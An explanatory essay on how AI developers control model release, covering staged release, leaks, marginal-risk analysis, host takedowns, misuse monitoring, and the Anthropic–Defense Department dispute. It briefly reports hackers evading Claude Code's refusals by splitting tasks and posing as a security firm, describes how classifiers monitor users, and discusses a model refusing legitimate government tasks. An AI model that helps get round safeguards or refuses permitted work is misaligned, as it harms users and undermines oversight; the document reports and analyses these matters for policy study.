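Developers have full control over their software until they publish it. They can decide not to build it, build it and keep it private, release it in stages, give it only to people who apply, or let anyone download it. Each option leaves them with less control than the one before. They can move to a less restrictive option later, but they can't take back what they have already released, and neither a licence nor a built-in safeguard restores much of the lost control. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) strongly emphasizes what developers do before they release a model's weights.

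### Not building it

Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast program that finds and labels objects in pictures. The paper on its third version, *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), ends with an unusual section about what people would do with it. Redmon and Farhadi hoped that most users were doing harmless things like counting zebras in a national park. But they noted that much of the field worked for Google and Facebook or took military money, and a footnote disclosed funding from the Office of Naval Research and Google. They wrote that researchers have "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing", but still put all the code online.

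In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because its military uses and the privacy problems "became impossible to ignore". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the exchange that prompted the announcement. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had just asked authors to describe the wider impact of their papers. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist in Toronto, wanted an example of a paper that someone should not submit because of its wider impact, and Redmon offered his own experience. Grosse also thought that predicting social effects was a job for specialists. Redmon called it "a really bad argument" that researchers needn't think about these effects because doing so is hard and others can do it for them. Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, thought Redmon could have done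 more good by staying and using his reputation to raise awareness, and others suggested that he work only on medical images.

Other developers released YOLOv4 on 23 April 2020, about two months later. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Neural Network* (2024) used that version and mentions in passing why the developers had changed. Redmon's departure therefore did not visibly reduce the supply of object detectors, and it could not affect the versions he had already published. Glover's example of the chemical weapons job raises the question of how far a ready replacement excuses an author who carries on. Redmon's departure did have one of the side effects Glover describes, since it left him free to do something else.

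According to his website, Redmon now works on the OlmoEarth models at Ai2, a research institute. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) describes them as open models that analyse satellite images, for example to map crops or find the causes of deforestation. They come with Ai2's own licence, which bars military and extractive-industry use, according to the software company Voxel51. So Redmon is publishing computer vision models again, but with restrictions and for a narrower purpose, close to what the people who mentioned medical images had in mind. A narrow purpose reduces misuse but doesn't rule it out, since OlmoEarth can also detect ships, which helps officials enforce fishing rules and might help a navy too.

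### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the company feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to learn from the small ones first.

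It spent the nine months on three kinds of work:

- Staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements.
- Four outside groups studied the model, after long negotiations over access. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people could recognise its text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it.
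- In May OpenAI published samples from all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could build detectors.

OpenAI's staff found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted much of the discussion. The Cornell group found that larger models brought diminishing returns in fooling human readers. This was a better reason to release the full version than the decline in discussion.

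Solaiman and colleagues call this "minimal evidence of misuse" and admit that governments and skilled criminals would not plan in public. Also, if nobody misuses a weak model while the strong one is withheld, watching forums can't show whether the strong one is harmless or withholding it prevented misuse.

Meanwhile, others were building their own copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated the model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. By November OpenAI had concluded that withholding the full model made little sense, because it had already described the method and released smaller versions. Developers who publish their method therefore give up some of the control they hope to keep by withholding the weights.

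Later assessments of the staged release of GPT-2 have been fairly favourable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes it as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The paper criticises staged release in general because the developer decides who gets early access, so auditors may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose the auditors instead. In 2023, Solaiman wrote that the GPT-2 release had caused debate but that some still recommended the method. Nine months was enough time for the studies OpenAI wanted. A finding of serious misuse in July would have tested the method harder, because it might have justified withholding the larger models but would not have recalled the 355-million-parameter model already released.

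### Access on application

A developer can choose a middle course between keeping a model private and making it public by giving the weights to selected people who promise not to pass them on. Meta tried this in February 2023 with the first Llama, which it sent to researchers who applied. By early March somebody had shared the weights over a peer-to-peer network, in which users send files directly to one another and no single site can remove them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) says the leak demonstrates how hard it is to enforce limits on who may have a model's weights. US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak in June. In July the company let anyone who accepted its licence download the next version.

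In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked after 12 days.

Leaks become very likely as the number of recipients grows. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the recipients are trustworthy and *p*, the chance that any one of them leaks the model, is half of one per cent. With 20 recipients the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 it is over 99 per cent. Access on application can therefore protect a model that a few dozen people need to study. OpenAI worked with four organisations and gave some of them a secure way to query the larger models instead of the file. An author who wants to serve a whole research community should expect the weights to become public, and should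 decide before sending them whether she could accept that.

### Estimating marginal risk

An author who is considering an open download needs to know how much harm it would add. People can already do a great deal of damage with existing tools, so it isn't enough that somebody could misuse the new one. Marginal risk is the difference the release makes:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

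Kapoor and colleagues break the estimate into six steps, borrowed from the way security engineers analyse threats, and work through them for sexual deepfakes.

1. *Name the threat.* Someone alters pictures of a person, without consent, to make them sexual. The people who do this are mostly individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, and their targets include people they know as well as celebrities.
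2. *Describe the existing risk.* People have long used Photoshop for this, and face-swapping programs became popular in the 2010s. By 2020 a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media sites can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across sites. Some open source projects discourage abuse, but people can get the software elsewhere.
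4. *Look for evidence of added harm.* Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the tuned model, a beginner can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Companies that host image models can block such requests, while users of open ones can get round the block. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
5. *Ask how easily others could defend against it.* The models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Websites can remove models tuned for this purpose, and legislators can punish makers and distributors, though anonymous and encrypted channels make that harder.
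6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Better safeguards on future models would not affect those already in circulation, and abusers may move to smaller sites that remove nothing.

They conclude that open models add "considerable marginal risk" here. Some of them worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which all have a stake in openness, so this finding is more credible than a reassuring one would have been.

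The third and fifth steps can change the answer a lot. If a release leads people to make 500 more abusive pictures a month and websites catch 40 per cent before they spread, 300 more pictures circulate each month. If the websites catch 60 per cent, 200 more do. A service that matches known images can't catch a new one until somebody reports it, so defences designed to stop known images may do worse against newly generated ones. A picture that nobody circulates can still harm the woman it depicts if she learns of it.

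Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. Such a study might show, for instance, that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, without checking whether a web search would give the same information. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what people already have.

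One weakness of the method is that its result depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues assess open image models as a class, whereas a developer in 2026 has to decide whether to release one more, and Stable Diffusion will exist whatever she does. A model of similar quality adds little risk to that baseline, but one that needs a single photograph of the victim instead of twenty could add a lot. If she would otherwise host the model herself, she should compare open release with hosting, without assuming that the hosted version's safeguards always work.

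Small increases in harm can also add up. If each of ten releases raises the harm by 10 per cent over the one before, every developer can truthfully call the effect of their own release modest, yet the total harm ends up about 2.6 times as high. Developers can partly correct for this by comparing a new model with the tools of two or three years ago as well as with last month's.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only risks that somebody has thought of and doesn't weigh them against the benefits of release. They also observe that nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide the work of keeping them safe. They ask developers to publish which precautions they have taken and which they expect others to take, so that a company adapting the model can see what remains for it to do.

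### The case for publishing weights

Withholding a model has costs too, and the people who bear them are mostly not the ones who would have misused it.

Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside and to test ways of making it safer. Their experiments can be repeated only if the same model remains available, and companies regularly retire the models they host. Some studies are impossible with a company's safeguards in place. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a team that simulated how people behave online and needed a model that would write the toxic things people write. To find out where a model's biases come from, researchers usually need the training data as well as the weights.

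Published weights also let small companies compete. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on specialised chips, which would have cost about $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024. A start-up that downloads them saves that money and can adapt the model to a language or trade that large companies neglect. A hospital can adapt the model without sending patients' records to anyone. Kapoor and colleagues warn that economists had hardly measured these benefits, and that open models don't make the market for chips less concentrated.

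The strongest argument for open release is about power. When a few companies host the models that everyone uses, they also decide what those models will discuss and how. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute regards preventing this concentration of power as the clearest reason for openness, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which she led, assesses the risks of open release and the alternatives to it.

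In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreign person use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time and switched both models off for every customer. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model for a company running its own copy.

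Some of these benefits don't require an open download. A developer can serve many researchers by giving them access on application, if she accepts the risk of a leak. Independence does require an open download, because people who need the developer's continuing permission to use a model still depend on her. She can't withdraw an openly released model, so others can build on it without the risk of losing access, but she also can't stop them from misusing it.

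### What hosting sites can do

Most developers publish through a website run by someone else, and its operators can still limit access to a project after the developer has lost control of it. They can hide the project from searches, require a login or an application form, or delete it.

Most of these measures have been tried on face-swapping code. They broke up the places where people shared videos but had little effect on the software. Volunteers had already moved the work to GitHub when Reddit banned the code's first forum in early 2018, and GitHub's later login requirement still let in anyone with an account.

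GPT-4chan was a more deliberate provocation. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned a public language model on posts from "Politically Incorrect", a board notorious for racism and misogyny on the anonymous forum 4chan. The training data was also public and contained over 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*, a university teaching case. Kilcher let the model post on the board and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

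In a discussion preserved on the model's Hugging Face page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, critics asked that users have to apply for access. One pointed to medical datasets, some of which require applicants to pass a course in research ethics. A defender of the release asked the critics to name a concrete harm that people could do with this model but not with GPT-2, GPT-J (the public model that Kilcher had fine-tuned) or "a simple database of swear words".

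That reply is an argument from marginal risk, and it is partly right, since anyone with enough skill could have repeated the training from public materials. But publishing the weights removed the need for that skill and the expense of training, and a ready-made generator of abuse is most useful to people who couldn't have built it. The argument also doesn't justify deploying the model on a forum whose users had not agreed to take part. In favor of release, Kilcher reported that the model did better than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, a surprising result that other researchers might have wanted to check.

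AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked. Hugging Face first restricted access with a hastily released gating feature, and soon blocked downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, and several had posted copies elsewhere. *GPT-4chan*, from the manual for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running language models at home, said that Hugging Face had shut the model down and gave two other downloads with installation instructions. A copy of the manual was still online in October 2024.

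The removal still had some value, because people had to search for what they could previously get with one click. That is enough to put off the merely curious, though the manual undid part of this effect. Hosts can probably achieve more by removing models made for a single abusive purpose, such as one tuned to generate nude images of a particular woman. Few people have a reason to preserve such models, and Kapoor and colleagues think removing them is feasible and warranted, even though the general model they were built on will stay in circulation.

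Hosts don't always remove models consistently. Hugging Face deleted several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder cited a ban on political uses in the terms of the underlying software, and the site's own rule against impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site continued to host similar models of Joe Biden. An author who publishes weights to escape the control of a few companies may still leave her users dependent on one website to get them. She can reduce that dependence by posting copies in several places, but then no single host can remove them all if she regrets the release.

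### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026 reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google signed the letter some days late and that Anthropic did not sign it. He accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Two days before that article, Anthropic's chief executive had replied to similar charges in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

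Nvidia and Anthropic both oppose a blanket ban, but they disagree about which models are dangerous enough to withhold. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. In late September Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, created a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it.

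Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no attackers who had used open models successfully for it, and defenders could use the same tools. But they were writing about much weaker models, and they explicitly assumed that better ones would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). To judge GLM-5.3, one would have to know what attackers can do with it that they could not do with the open models of July, and evidence that it is good at hacking does not establish this.

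Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That could help ordinary companies by giving them a model with better safeguards. It would do little to stop attackers, who could keep using the Chinese models or strip the safeguards from the American ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that private developers currently have little incentive to build safeguards that last.

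No one can be sure that the supply of Chinese open-weight models will continue. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi called for openness, security and "controllability" in a speech in July. The government has not decided how to balance openness against the other two.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers tie release to concrete, testable safety criteria and delay it when a model fails them. This is more practical now than it was for OpenAI in 2019, because by the time a developer finishes an open-weight model, people have usually been using closed, hosted models of similar ability for some months. The companies that run the hosted models can see at least some of the misuse, and if they publish what they see, the developer can learn from it before releasing the weights. Their reports will understate the danger, because hosted models refuse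 some requests and users know that the company may be watching.

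## Hosted access and contract terms

A company that offers hosted access can monitor its users, and it knows each customer's account and usually their payment details. Every customer has also accepted its terms. Contract claims are weak against people who run downloaded weights, but a host seldom needs to sue because it can cut off a customer who breaks its terms. It is then up to the customer to dispute the decision.

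### From a usage policy to a closed account

Enforcement starts with a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses much as a RAIL licence does. The host can revise the policy for everyone at once, unlike an author who has granted an irrevocable licence.

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Northern District of California ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, Judge Rita Lin describes the technical measures that support the company's policy for its language model, Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which includes refusing some requests. On the commercial version, separate safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene.

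Hosts commonly screen for misuse with classifiers, which are small models that score how likely each request or answer is to be harmful. If the score is high, the host may block the answer, warn the customer, or send the conversation to an employee, who can suspend the account.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case that involved most of these steps. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. They got round the model's refusals by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September, too late to prevent every break-in. The company spent ten days working out how far the campaign went, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

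### What the misuse reports count

Developers publish some figures on misuse, though the figures count different things. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert propaganda operations. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. The ban Anthropic was enforcing protects its business, and Henderson and Lemley expected companies to enforce that kind of term first.

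OpenAI had gained users, added ways to upload images and put more effort into reviewing them, so its eightyfold increase does not mean that abuse rose eightyfold. Such figures count only the misuse a company found, so they cannot show how much it missed. The companies also choose which cases to describe.

The figures don't show what banned users did next. Given the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, some probably opened another account, and others may have moved to an open-weight model, where nobody can ban them. Researchers can rarely follow people after a ban, which they would need to do to find out whether hosting reduces harm overall.

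### What monitoring costs

A host that looks for misuse has to run software over everybody's conversations, including those about an illness or a divorce. Tracking the users of downloaded models raises the same privacy objection. The objection is somewhat weaker for hosted models because customers know their words go to somebody else's computer, but few will have thought about who might read them.

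Wrongly flagging innocent customers is hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose a host has a million customers, 1,000 of whom are misusing the model. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the misusers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 900 misusers and 9,990 others, so about eleven in twelve flagged customers are innocent.

If employees then check each flagged account, clearing 98 per cent of the innocent people and confirming 90 per cent of the misusers, the host bans 810 misusers and about 200 innocent people. That is far better than banning everyone the classifier flags, but it requires employees to read the conversations of nearly 10,000 innocent people.

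Hosted access also lets a private company decide what its customers may do. This matters little when customers can easily switch providers, but more when all the best models have similar policies. Anyone who can give the host orders can also have customers cut off, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models because of a US export rule.

In most disputes over these rules, the host is the stronger party, and a customer who loses an account can do little about it. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was an exception because the customer was the stronger party.

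### Claude on military systems

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

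Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Claude Gov's monitoring recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitoring could not block anything. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the company also could not read the department's prompts, change a model once it was in use or shut it off. It therefore had much less control than hosts usually do:

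| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on defence systems | Openly published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the customer known? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Who accepts the terms? | Every customer | The platform companies | People who use the official download |
| Can the developer see requests? | Yes | No | No |
| What can block a request? | Training and live safeguards | Training only | Training, which users can undo |
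| Can the developer cut off use? | Yes | Not for a model already supplied | No |

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

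Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and a mistake could be grave. This is mainly a worry about faulty software, and a better model might remove it. The surveillance ban was mostly about harm from how the software is used. Anthropic thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

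Michael later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had offered to let the department telephone the company in real time to ask for exceptions to the bans. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander would understandably not want an urgent decision to depend on whether a supplier answers the phone.

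On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin points out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

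Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

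Hegseth made the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic heard of them on 4 March. Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract that day and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Google only had to let a contract lapse when it stopped supplying AI for the Pentagon's drone imagery in 2018. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it, if they remained in force, would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

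### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress sends challenges under one of the statutes straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It filed both on 9 March. The statutes define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
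| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who decided the case | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won 2–1 on 25 September |

The two courts had already issued differing interim rulings in the spring. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation before it. The judges thought financial harm to one company weighed less than the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

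In her August ruling, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress was worried about hidden sabotage by hostile actors, and Anthropic had openly argued over a contract. The government first claimed that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but it later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin found nothing to support that fear except the company's questions and public criticism.

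She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less drastic measures, but the record contains no sign that he did. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the four-page assessment while he was negotiating with the company. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to end all business with Anthropic. According to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers who summarised the case, Lin's final judgment cancelled the section 3252 designation.

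In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on what Anthropic trains into the model. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority found "ample support" for treating this as a risk under section 4713, which covers risks caused by anyone.

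Lin had described the same two incidents but gave them much less weight. One of the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The disagreement over the operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

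Neither incident looks like sabotage. But a model that refuses a legitimate request stops work whatever its maker intended, so it matters whether section 4713 requires bad intent. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that it does, but "otherwise manipulate" could also cover acts done without bad intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

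Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic. Courthouse News reported that at the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and noted that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile nations and other bad actors.

### Whether the government was punishing speech

Different wording can't explain all of the disagreement, since both courts also had to decide whether the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its opinions.

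Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department kept buying from it. The department went on negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It made the designation only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term, so the majority concludes that the refusal caused the designation.

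Lin drew the opposite conclusion from mostly the same events. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a high security clearance and praised its work. Nobody called the company a risk until the argument became public. Michael's memo complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated such remarks as direct evidence of motive.

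The majority explains well why the department stopped buying Claude, but is less convincing on why the department also labelled the company a security risk, when Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's best answer is that ending its own contract would not have kept Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can deal with subcontractors and that Michael never raised this concern in his memo.

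The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because nothing was urgent. Section 4713 allows the department to delay notice in an urgent case, and the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic learned of the decision promptly and could contest it afterwards.

### A supplier's refusal and a government's needs

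Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The danger is real, but it comes from restrictions in the model's training. A contractual ban can't shut down a model, and removing the ban would not by itself change the model's behavior. But a signed promise to allow "all lawful uses" would have given the department some assurance, because the supplier would break its contract if it then trained the model to refuse them.

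The department and its contractors could also test each version before using it, and the model would not change afterwards. But tests can't cover every situation that arises in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". That description applies equally to the models of companies that accepted the department's terms.

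The wider argument for the government is about who answers for military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. The argument is strongest where a restriction is vague, because somebody has to decide whether a particular programme counts as mass surveillance. If the supplier decides, it has something close to a veto.

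A supplier also has good reasons to refuse. Anthropic had tested Claude and thought it would make mistakes that kill people. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a company that supplied it for autonomous weapons despite believing this would knowingly contribute to any wrongs that followed. Restricting a model to "lawful" uses also protects people less if the law has not caught up with the technology, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

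The department can insist on unrestricted tools, the company can decline to sell them, and the department can buy from someone else. Lin explicitly left the department free to do that. The two sides are fighting over whether the government can also penalise the company that declined.

The penalty is narrower than Hegseth first announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Justice Department conceded in court that, under section 3252, contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the department. Under section 4713, the label keeps the military and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors less certain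 about what counts as a risk. A smaller supplier might well give in before a dispute went that far.

### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

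The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The section 4713 designation stands until the full court acts.

Anthropic has kept its two bans, but it could not make the department obey them. If someone had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it from the press. Its only real leverage was that the department very much wanted Claude. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, even though the agency is part of the department that had just declared the company a risk.

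Anthropic's refusal may have had little effect on what the military does with AI. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The two companies disagree about how effective the safeguards in that deal are, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called them "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

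## When the law holds the author liable

The woman in a sexual deepfake has no contract with the developer of the model, so she has to rely on the general law if she wants compensation from the developer. The obvious person to sue is the man who made the picture. She is more likely to consider the developer if she can't find him or he has no money. Regulators and prosecutors can also act against developers, even if she doesn't sue.

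### Negligence and other people's crimes

To win a negligence claim, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Learned Hand, the judge who required accomplices to want the crime to succeed, suggested a test for reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a nudity filter would take a developer 40 hours, worth $2,000, and would stop 30 abusive pictures that each do $5,000 of harm, even allowing for users who remove it. Leaving it out saves $2,000 and costs other people $150,000.

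Duty and causation are harder to show when someone else's crime comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The criminal's free choice to do harm often breaks the causal link, but US courts generally make an exception when the risk of that same crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Two cases suggest how foreseeable the crime has to be.

In 1999 a man bought Amy Boyer's workplace address from Docusearch, an online information broker, then drove there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held in *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) that stalking was foreseeable enough for brokers to owe a duty of care to the people whose details they sell. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers over their marketing. New York's highest court found that the manufacturers owed them no duty, because foreseeability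 alone does not create one. The court was concerned about the very large number of possible claimants and the many sellers and buyers between a manufacturer and a shooter.

Someone who publishes model weights knows neither the user nor the victim, and so looks more like the gun manufacturers. A hosted service that receives a woman's photograph with a request to undress her is much closer to Docusearch, which a customer asked about a specific, named person.

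Even if the developer owed a duty of care to a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake, she might recover little in damages. US courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes distress without physical injury, and distress is often the main harm such a deepfake causes.

### Helping someone else break the law

Secondary liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrongdoing. US courts have developed the doctrine most fully in copyright law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the main cases.

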